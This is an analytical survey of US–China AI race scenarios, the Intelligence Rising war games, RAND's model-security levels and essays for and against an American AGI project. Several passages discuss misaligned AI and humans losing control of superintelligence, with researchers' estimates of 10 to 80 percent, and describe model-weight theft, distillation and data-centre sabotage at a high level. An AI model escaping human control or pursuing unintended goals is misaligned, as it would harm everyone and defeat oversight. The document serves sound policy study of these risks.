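# Scenarios, war games and forecasts of US–China competition over advanced AI

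## What the scenarios and exercises are, and the terms they use

Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have written scenarios and run exercises about how the United States and China might compete to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of them concern the same few dangers: one country might steal the other's models, the country that is behind might start a war, or both might hurry so much that they lose control of the AI they build. Some also describe how the two countries might avoid these dangers, usually through an agreement between their governments.

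In a simplified war game, two small teams sit in separate rooms, one playing the US government and the other the Chinese government. Partway through, the Chinese team learns that the best American model is several months ahead of its own. It could spend more on research to close the gap, use spies to steal the American model, attack the data centres where the model runs, or offer talks. The team has to commit to a move before it knows what the US team is doing, and it may keep the move secret. A facilitator then decides the combined result of both teams' moves, and the next turn begins. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that runs in roughly this way, with two more teams playing technology companies.

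If the Beijing team attacks in a war game, that does not show that China would attack. The other kinds of work on the subject also have limits.

### Five kinds of work

A forecast scenario describes one course of events that its authors find likely. One example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call it their best guess and aim to predict accurately rather than recommend a course of action. The scenario gives specific dates and quantities, so readers can later check its predictions.

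That detail gives the whole story a low probability. If a story has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it falls to about 11 percent. But many other stories may lead to the same outcome. A spy might copy a model in February or in August, or a hacker or a bribed supplier might do it. The chance that somebody steals the model adds up over all these stories, so it can be high even when each of them is unlikely. A wrong month or a wrong culprit is therefore only weak evidence against the broader claim that theft is likely.

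Readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because each one makes it easier to picture. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own method has this problem, and that a best guess "might still not be that likely". A narrative also doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of. For example, the year in the title *AI 2027* was the single year its authors thought most likely for AGI when they published, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later.

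Government planners often describe several possible futures instead of one. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined six uncertain factors into five contrasting narratives that officials can use to test policies. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each. Because planners don't claim that any one narrative will come true, a set like this is harder to score afterwards.

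An advocacy essay argues for a course of action, such as a national project, which is a government-led programme that concentrates a country's work on AGI or superintelligence. It can lay out what one would have to believe for the policy to make sense, but its author chooses where the argument stops, often just before the hard part. For example, an essay can call for beating China to AGI without saying what America should do with its lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether America, with one year before China catches up, would hack the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth.

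A recommended plan can also contain a forecast of what would happen if it were followed, and readers have to keep the two apart. *AI 2040* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes itself as primarily a recommendation. The group does not expect governments to carry out the plan as written, but it does predict the consequences if they did. A refusal by Washington or Beijing to sign anything would therefore not show the forecast to be wrong, but evidence that inspectors cannot find hidden chips would count against it.

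In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an imagined situation, structured by turns or questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between the decision game, in which participants answer questions about a prompt for an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to prepare. Intelligence Rising and RAND's later Day After AGI series are both tabletop exercises. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) reserves the word "wargame" for events with at least two opposing sides that have an equal chance to affect the outcome, and notes that the defence community uses it much more loosely. The distinction matters because, if every participant plays an American official, the exercise can show how such officials might argue, but whoever wrote the script decides how Beijing responds.

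Players in a war game look for an advantage over real opponents, so one of them usually finds a move that a lone author would have missed. The Hoover Institution, a research institute building an open archive of war games, says their value lies in the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome, not in predicting what will happen. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, notes that this position is awkward. Most war games are about the future, so their sponsors need knowledge with some predictive value, yet veteran gamers widely accept that games do not predict.

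If 30 out of 40 games ended in an attack, that would not mean the chance of a real attack is 75 percent, because the games are not 40 draws from the real world. They share a starting position, a set of rules and often a facilitator. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators had designed the game themselves, resolved many moves by their own judgment and deliberately set technical progress faster than their own median estimates. The results depend as much on the players. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China (eight were fully remote), and many players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. Such a record can show that informed people, given this situation, considered an attack and had reasons for it.

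An article in Lawfare points out that most wargames are descriptive or correlational studies, unsuited to finding causes. To learn whether a large lead in AI provokes attacks, a designer would have to run many games that differ only in the size of the lead. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts against using US–China combat games to study deterrence and escalation, which require very different information.

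A game-theory model uses no human players. It specifies who can act, what each can do and how much each values every result, and the best choices are then derived from these assumptions. Suppose Beijing believes that an American success would ruin it with probability q, at a loss of L. An attack would stop the American project with probability s and bring losses of C, including those from retaliation. Attacking is the better choice if s × q × L is greater than C. If L is 100, C is 10 and s is 50 percent, that means any q above 20 percent. The derivation is exact and shows how the decision depends on q, but it cannot show whether leaders in Beijing put q at 5 percent or 50, or whether they reason this way at all.

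### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The gap between the two might be short, since AI research is itself intellectual work. Once AI systems do most AI research, their abilities could rise very quickly, which is called an intelligence explosion. Writers disagree about how fast it would go, and some doubt that it would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues prefer the term "radically transformative AI", for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

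Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Developers may not notice it because they train a model on data rather than writing out its behaviour. In a race between two countries, misalignment could mean that neither wins.

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI, which depends mostly on the number and quality of chips. What a developer can do with a given stock of chips depends on its methods. Algorithmic secrets are the methods and design knowledge that go into a model, whether they are in code, in documents or in an engineer's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, reaching the same performance a year later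 takes just over a third of the compute.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) treats them as the main thing to protect because they are the product of everything a developer spent on compute, data and methods. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without that spending, but still needs enough chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

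A country that steals a model's weights gets a working model at once, but only that model. Stealing secrets, meaning the methods used to build models, can help it build one model after another, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that it also needs the chips, data and engineers to use those methods. Secrets are also harder to guard, because an important method may be short enough to slip out in a conversation at a party, whereas a leading model's weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few locked-down servers.

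Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can transfer some ability without anyone stealing the weights. RAND lists it among 38 ways to attack a model. Securing the server doesn't prevent distillation if the attacker can query the model enough as a customer.

The lead is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level of ability. If an American company reached some level in January and a Chinese company reaches it in July, the lead is six months. The figure depends on whether one compares released models or those companies keep for internal use. It also doesn't measure how much more the leader can do. A six-month lead is a modest gap in ability when progress is slow, but could be an enormous one during an intelligence explosion.

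### RAND's security levels

Most authors describe how well a company guards its model weights from rivals using the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. The table gives the rough size of the largest operation in each class, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
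| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
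| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most attacks of that level's class. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's term in its draft standard for AI data centres.

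The levels are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred operations of the SL4 class every year. If a hundred independent attempts on a company each had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87 percent. A company can also be at different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods.

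### Four questions

The Beijing team's options in the opening case lead to the four questions on which the scenarios and exercises differ most.

A scenario's outcome depends partly on what a rival can steal. In a scenario that assumes SL2 security and determined spies, the two countries will have similar AI capabilities whatever they spend on research. If the model weights are safe but the methods leak, the outcome depends much more on each country's supply of chips.

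A long lead might let the leader slow down and check its models for misalignment, but if the lead is only a few weeks, any pause could let the other side overtake it.

Preventive sabotage means disabling a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or physical force, before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. To attempt it, a government has to believe that such an advantage is coming, that it can detect this in time, and that a strike would work with consequences it could accept. Authors who reach opposite conclusions about war often differ on just one of these beliefs.

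A deal is possible only if both governments prefer it to the race and each has some assurance that the other is not cheating. Verification is the inspection and monitoring that provide this assurance. While drafting its plan, the AI Futures Project wanted the two countries to agree on a pause, but realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist yet. It then added a crash programme for verification to an earlier part of the story.

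## The Intelligence Rising role-play games, 2020–2024

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play exercise on AI strategy that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out in July 2017 with Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, but Avin developed the exercise over the next two years with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. They ran more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players, which they described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019).

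In most of these early games, players picked their own roles and could try anything. The facilitator asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, and suggested that about one action in ten be something they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1 percent and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI also existed by then, and people who knew the system were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe.

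Avin and colleagues had some evidence that role-play can help with prediction. In experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, both experts and novices did badly when asked to imagine themselves as the people in a conflict and predict what those people would decide. Groups that took on the roles and argued with each other came much closer to the real decisions. The researchers could compare these predictions with what had actually happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to AGI in the 2030s.

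The free-form games varied so much that patterns were hard to see. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, a larger group turned the exercise into a tabletop game with fixed teams and rules. The game then moved online because of the pandemic, and the rules of the online version changed little across the games described below.

### How a game works

Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft for the US and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for persuasion and lawmaking, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. Each team also has a stock of AI "talent", which in the later games stood for researchers, data and compute together.

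Teams spend talent on a technology tree, a chart showing which inventions depend on which. It has one lane for language models and another for AI that learns by trial and error, and the cards become more powerful over four levels. The top level has two systems that would transform society. One is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues its own goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do as much as AGI.

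According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins by safely developing either of these systems. It can also win by holding a three-point lead over the next highest in one of its powers, or in its budget, for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone builds a transformative system without enough safety work.

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. The facilitator first describes the state of the world. The teams negotiate, and then each assigns all its talent and chooses two actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have chosen. In one turn, for example, the Chinese government might publicly invest in chip factories and secretly try to break into Alphabet's systems to copy its research. The US government might offer more visas to AI researchers and ask Alphabet to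 build autonomous weapons. Alphabet might open laboratories in Europe and Africa while its researchers work on the next language model, and Tencent might pay for university scholarships. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw moves of this kind in their games.

The facilitator resolves all actions at once by rolling six-sided dice, on which a five or a six is a success. A team that rolls three dice and needs at least one success has about a 70 percent chance. If the break-in works, the facilitator tells the Chinese team privately, and Alphabet may not find out for several turns. If Alphabet's research works, it gains a point of talent and can then build a product that earns money or a propaganda tool that adds soft power. New technologies also bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which wear down stability unless somebody deals with them. Every second turn, the facilitator also uses dice to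 decide a US presidential election, taking into account factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

Much depends on the facilitator, because players can propose almost any action and the rules cannot cover them all. For example, when the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator usually makes it pass an extra check, which represents opposition in Congress or a court challenge. Chinese teams mostly face no such check. The study's finding that nationalisation comes more easily to China and often helps it therefore partly reflects what the games' designers already believed. The games are not independent evidence for that belief about the two political systems, though the designers may well be right.

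### Where the findings come from

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games in the study between September 2020 and July 2024. The study came out in 2024 and appeared in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. Its data are the three facilitators' recollections. They filled in a form about the main events after only 17 of the games, and wrote reports to clients about roughly a quarter of them. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms they had filled in. Each facilitator then wrote a separate list of insights, and Saeri led a session in which they sorted the lists into clusters.

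The study gives few numbers for the patterns it reports, using phrases like "most games" or "quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether the losing side attacked in eight games or in twenty. A war in the last ten minutes of a game is also easier to remember three years later than an agreement that held, and for 26 of the games there was no form to check those memories against. The three wrote separate lists, which helps a little, but they had been swapping lessons for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

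In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. They could therefore propose sensible moves for an AI laboratory, but their expertise was of little use in judging how China's leaders would decide whether to attack one. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk or worry about it. Most of the others were for courses, student groups and think tanks, and four were for AI companies. The study's breakdown of clients has no category for governments, although Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), from the charity that now runs the game, mentions government policy teams among its clients.

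### Safety, attacks and chips

Players who run companies spend a lot of time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety matters, while assigning most of their own researchers to making AI more capable. They tend to turn to safety only near the end, or try to get governments to pay for it. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy a transformative system the choice to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

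This is the most striking result in the study, since many of the players cared about AI safety in real life and might have been expected to be unusually willing to wait. But the rules discouraged waiting. The game was nearly over by that point, and a team that waited could expect to win nothing, whereas a real company that waits six months still exists afterwards. Some groups did agree to pause before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS, which seems to have been easier than giving up a system that had already been built, and those games often went better.

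The teams usually split into national blocs. The players for the Chinese government and its company often spent most of their turns planning together at one table, though nobody had told them to. When either bloc came close to a transformative system, the other sometimes attacked to stop it. The attacker most often used cyber power, but some teams sent troops, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. Players on the losing side felt that the other side's success would threaten their state's existence, so an attack seemed justified. China was also more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, because an American accident could then be as worrying as an American victory.

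Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that fighting never improved the outcome in the games. It destroyed data centres and safety research, killed people, and gave whoever was left a reason to deploy AI quickly before the next attack.

The rules made preventive sabotage an easier choice than it would be in reality. A real government would first have to conclude that its rival's lead was about to become decisive, and intelligence agencies might disagree about that for years. Players knew when a lead was about to become decisive, because under the rules a safe transformative system won the game. They also knew that the game would end that afternoon, so they didn't have to live with the retaliation.

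Taiwan came up often because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded the island mainly for compute, aiming to seize the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. Other Chinese teams tried a blockade. American research slowed but did not stop, since factories elsewhere kept working, and the two countries trusted each other less afterwards. China gained compute of its own if it could get the captured factories running again.

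That conclusion depends on how many chips the rest of the world can make. The facilitators had assumed that TSMC's new plant in Arizona would produce chips by 2026 or 2027. When they wrote the study, they expected 2028 and noted that the plant would have much less capacity than the Taiwanese ones. A real disruption could therefore be worse than in their games. The finding also concerns sudden, violent cuts in supply, and export controls that tighten over several years might not provoke the same reaction.

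### Theft and treaties

Stealing AI was among the players' most common actions. Governments hacked companies from the first turns onwards, companies hacked each other, and some teams used older methods, such as bribing employees. The thefts were often secret, so a team could spend hours building a lead and learn near the end that its rival had stolen everything. The game treats stolen model weights and stolen methods largely alike. A successful theft moves the thief forward whether or not it has enough chips to run what it stole.

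Late in the game, one bloc was often ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in cyber power. A theft on the final turn could then erase the lead in AI research. This was one way several teams could reach a transformative system together. Each team then rolled separately for the safety of its own system, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. If each of three systems independently had an 80 percent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51 percent of the time. A theft that lets another team catch up can therefore make the world less safe, even if the thief is as careful as the victim.

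Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Most attempts came too late, when one side was about to win and little time was left to work out terms. If there was a treaty, the facilitator could run an optional "defection check", asking each team in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of talent chose to cheat.

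Asking the question may itself have caused some of the cheating, because it reminds a team that it could break its promise and implies that now is the time. To cheat, a real company under inspection would need engineers, electricity and a building full of chips, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. Still, the check shows that a treaty has to make cheating hard enough that a team with a strong reason to do it gives up the idea.

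Elections also threatened agreements. When the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president's team often dropped the previous strategy, and other countries could no longer rely on American promises. Chinese teams were more consistent. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were poor at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so this pattern may partly reflect how a mostly young and highly educated group imagines a Republican president.

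The study concludes that good outcomes almost always require coordination between countries and between companies. Avin and colleagues had already found in the early games that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to do well. They also noticed that players who were inclined to cooperate reached agreements more easily. It is therefore hard to tell whether the agreements caused the good outcomes, because such players might share safety research and avoid attacking people even without an agreement.

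Separating the effect of a treaty from that of the players would require randomly assigning groups to games with and without a ready-made agreement. The study had no comparison group of any kind. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of ready-made policies for governing advanced AI, but the study excludes the games that used it. Even without random assignment, those games could have provided a rough test of another finding, that governments react too slowly. Under the original rules, companies could race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and players had to invent every policy themselves in half an hour. The slow policy could therefore reflect how governments behave or just the difficulty of the players' task.

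### How the facilitators changed their minds

After four years of running the games, the three facilitators were much more worried that fear of losing the race could lead to a direct military conflict. They had also become more accepting of the idea that China might win. They live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but they thought a Chinese victory that left Western countries self-governing would be far better than a global catastrophe.

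They then came to see an agreement on autonomy as critical in cases where a single system comes to dominate. Before anyone builds a transformative system, the democratic and authoritarian powers would promise that whoever builds one first will let the other keep its form of government. This promise addresses the fear that made losing teams attack. A promise to slow down would not remove that fear, because one side would still win eventually.

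The winner might break its word once nobody could stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think both sides might have to build technical safeguards into their AI and let each other check them, but they don't know whether this is possible. It would mean opening their most sensitive security projects to a rival. Taiwan is another obstacle, because Beijing would have to accept limits on a claim it has never given up.

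Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more at ease about China partly because of how players portrayed it. Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as American ones, and when China won, somebody had often done the safety work. But the people playing China were mostly Europeans and Americans interested in AI safety, and they may have given Beijing their own priorities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a confident portrayal of an actor is accurate. The case for an agreement on autonomy is stronger here than the case for trusting China with safety, because it rests only on the assumption that a government will fear for its survival.

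The facilitators were surprised by the speed of real progress. They had sped up AI in the game partly to challenge players' assumptions and partly so that the world's politics would still be recognisable at the end, but by 2024 the game's pace looked closer to reality than their own forecasts had been. The tree was less accurate about who would make the advances. It gave the leading roles to giant companies, whereas much of the best work came from smaller ones such as OpenAI, which the authors list as a limitation of the game. They also note that the three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and call for other teams to build and run their own games.

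### Later versions and the film

Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity that Avin chairs, has run the game since 2022. It counted about 50 games in all by April 2024 and had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training. It had not yet published its evaluation of what players learn. According to the Charity Commission's register, its income in the year to April 2025 was about £306,000, and the game is still its main activity.

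By March 2025 players could take the part of OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, which partly fixes the problem with smaller companies. In an interview for Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that month, Gruetzemacher said the race in the game was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the same was now happening in reality. He hoped to run the game for members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that some coordination on AI development would benefit national security.

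The charity also helped to design and referee three larger games for a documentary project, and passed £150,000 of donations to the production company, Nice Light. The film, also called *Intelligence Rising*, came out in 2026. The British Council's entry credits the film's war game to Marc Warner, co-founder of the AI company Faculty. The players include people from the United States, Europe and China, and some are political and military figures who are closer to real decision-makers than most of the people in the 43 games.

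The players in the film *Intelligence Rising* (2026) knew they were on camera, as Elena Rubashevska pointed out in a review. They sat in a futuristic set, and the film added ominous music to the scenes. She also found the group overwhelmingly Western and male. A politician who would consider a secret attack in a closed room might not propose one in front of an audience, and a director has reason to keep the tensest moments. The filmmakers want to use the film mainly for persuasion and training. Their appeal for donations, Creative Visions' *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, describes plans to show it to decision-makers and run war games in the United States and elsewhere.

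## Essays for and against an American national AGI project, 2024–2026

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded from their games that good outcomes almost always required coordination between the rival countries. In June 2024, shortly before the last of those games, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should win the race before negotiating.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than humans. He set out his case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he has money riding on the subject. The series is partly a forecast of what the US government will do and partly advocacy for a national project. Both parts depend on five claims:

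1. Superintelligence will decide which country is militarily dominant, even if the other has nuclear weapons.
2. China can catch up, mainly by stealing algorithmic secrets and model weights.
3. No private company can stop a determined state from stealing them.
4. A lead of a year or two would give America time to make its AI safe, but a lead of a month or two would not.
5. No treaty would hold while both countries still had a chance of winning.

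The essay on the military stakes, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares a lead in superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would put a country as far ahead as the coalition was. He thinks the trailing country's nuclear weapons would not protect it, because the leader could find its submarines and shoot down its missiles. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

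China was behind in 2024, but Aschenbrenner thought it could catch up by building faster or by stealing. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and its own AI chips were only two to three times worse for the money. He thought American methods might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that a researcher could explain the key ones in an hour's call. Stolen model weights would matter more later, because if China copied a model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion even from far behind.

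In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that competition keeps companies from preventing the theft of their secrets. If strict security slowed research by 10 percent, a company that adopted it would fall behind its American competitors, so each of them puts it off. Yet the country would be better off accepting that delay and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that even a company that tried its hardest would probably fail against a top-priority Chinese operation. (RAND's SL5 describes attacks of this class.) A government can vet staff, jail people who leak and guard data centres like military bases.

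A lead helps with safety because it gives the leader time to pause development. If America is two years ahead and stops for six months to check a model for misalignment, it is still 18 months ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, the same pause leaves it four months behind.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. With superintelligence, a side that gained a few months by cheating might win outright. He would therefore offer China terms only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. The Intelligence Rising facilitators wanted a similar promise of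 autonomy, but before anyone had built a transformative system.

### From the premises to a government project

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this claim descriptive, and adds that if the project is coming anyway, an early start is better. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the cloud companies, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach describes the essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. This overstates the essay, which allows for nationalisation but does not expect it.

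Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project and argued that it should. If no project exists by the end of 2028, his prediction will have been wrong, but neither outcome would show whether a project was a good idea.

The argument depends most on the claim about military power. If that claim were false, America could safely come second and catch up later, as it can with a new kind of missile. It would not need to race, and a treaty would be much less fragile because a country that cheated would gain less.

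The claims about theft support government protection for the labs, but they don't quite establish Aschenbrenner's view that security alone requires a government project. A government could vet staff and guard data centres while the companies stayed separate and nobody tried to speed up development. To justify merging the companies, he needs his two other arguments, that a chief executive should not have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies will not slow down together at a dangerous moment unless somebody can make them.

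The safety benefit depends on whether the people in charge would use their lead to slow down. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed a finished system for safety, although the game's rules discouraged waiting. A government that has just spent trillions of dollars to beat China might also find it hard to stop for six months.

Some early critics instead questioned when AGI would arrive. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later date would make a national project less urgent but would not change the reasoning about theft and war.

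### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress within six months. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, put it first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most authors call superintelligence.

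The Commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that manufacturers would fill orders for them first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each supported the AGI programme.

Neither step deals with espionage or misalignment. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning this is a serious gap, because a programme that pays companies with poor security to go faster also speeds up China.

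Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, defended it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. His answer addresses who should own the system, but neither government would control it if it were misaligned.

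Kuiken also thought that Washington should always assume China might be further ahead than it appeared, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. This assumption is prudent if surprise would be fatal, but it also means that no evidence that China is behind could remove the reason to race.

### What Gladstone's interviews found

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) takes security as its starting point. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI spent a year studying what an American project would need. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers, and toured a data centre with former special forces operators.

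Harris and Harris concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model, and said they went unfixed for months. At other times, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. But the flaws show only that theft was possible, and readers cannot check what the anonymous insiders knew. The advice to assume that Beijing has every American lab's algorithmic secrets is a cautious rule for planning, and Harris and Harris say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies would have received them. They also found that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024.

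Aschenbrenner had written mainly about theft, and the interviews added much about sabotage. The former operators thought a cheap attack could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Many of the parts in such buildings come from China, whose government could tamper with them or delay deliveries. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that a race might end with Chinese spies watching an American lab get close to superintelligence, copying what they needed, quietly sabotaging the lab and letting Chinese companies finish the work.

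Government ownership would not remove these weaknesses, because a project that bought the same parts would have the same risks. Harris and Harris think data centres have to be designed from the beginning to protect against China. Strict vetting would also keep some of the best people out of the project, since a senior researcher at one leading lab said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide, so China would know about it from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. The interviews are much better evidence that private labs are insecure than that a national project would be secure.

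Harris and Harris also asked 12 current and former lab researchers about misalignment. The researchers typically put the chance that humans would lose control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent, and those with a financial interest in a lab did not differ noticeably from the rest. A dozen people from the investigators' own network cannot establish the true figure. But an official who accepts even the 10 percent estimate would be approving a project with that chance of ending in disaster for everyone. Harris and Harris are optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough, and want several leaders with different responsibilities to approve each dangerous step.

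### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They accept that superintelligence would bring military dominance. But if China believes this too, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and its reason to attack the project would be as strong as America's reason to build it. Both countries would also be tempted to skip safety work, which makes it more likely that neither controls the result. Even an American victory could be dangerous for Americans, because a few people might control a system too powerful for courts and elections to restrain.

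Aschenbrenner had seen part of this problem. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", and hoped that the offer he proposed making to China would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But the offer would come just when an attack was China's last chance to avoid defeat. Beijing would also have to trust the winner to keep its word, as with the facilitators' autonomy agreement.

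A payoff table shows how much the danger matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) scores the outcomes for one country as a supporter of racing would see them, and stresses that only the order of the scores matters. The right-hand column subtracts three points whenever either country races, assuming that a war or a misaligned superintelligence would hurt both, whoever caused it.

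| What the countries do | Score without the danger | Score with a shared danger of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −3 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each country a higher score whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, though both could have had 3. In the right-hand column, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each country does best if neither races, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too. They think the real situation is a trust dilemma.

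If the danger is 3, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the danger is only 1.5, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back. If the danger is below 1, it should race whatever its rival does. So two people can agree about everything in the table and still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks misalignment is a smaller danger or trusts Beijing less.

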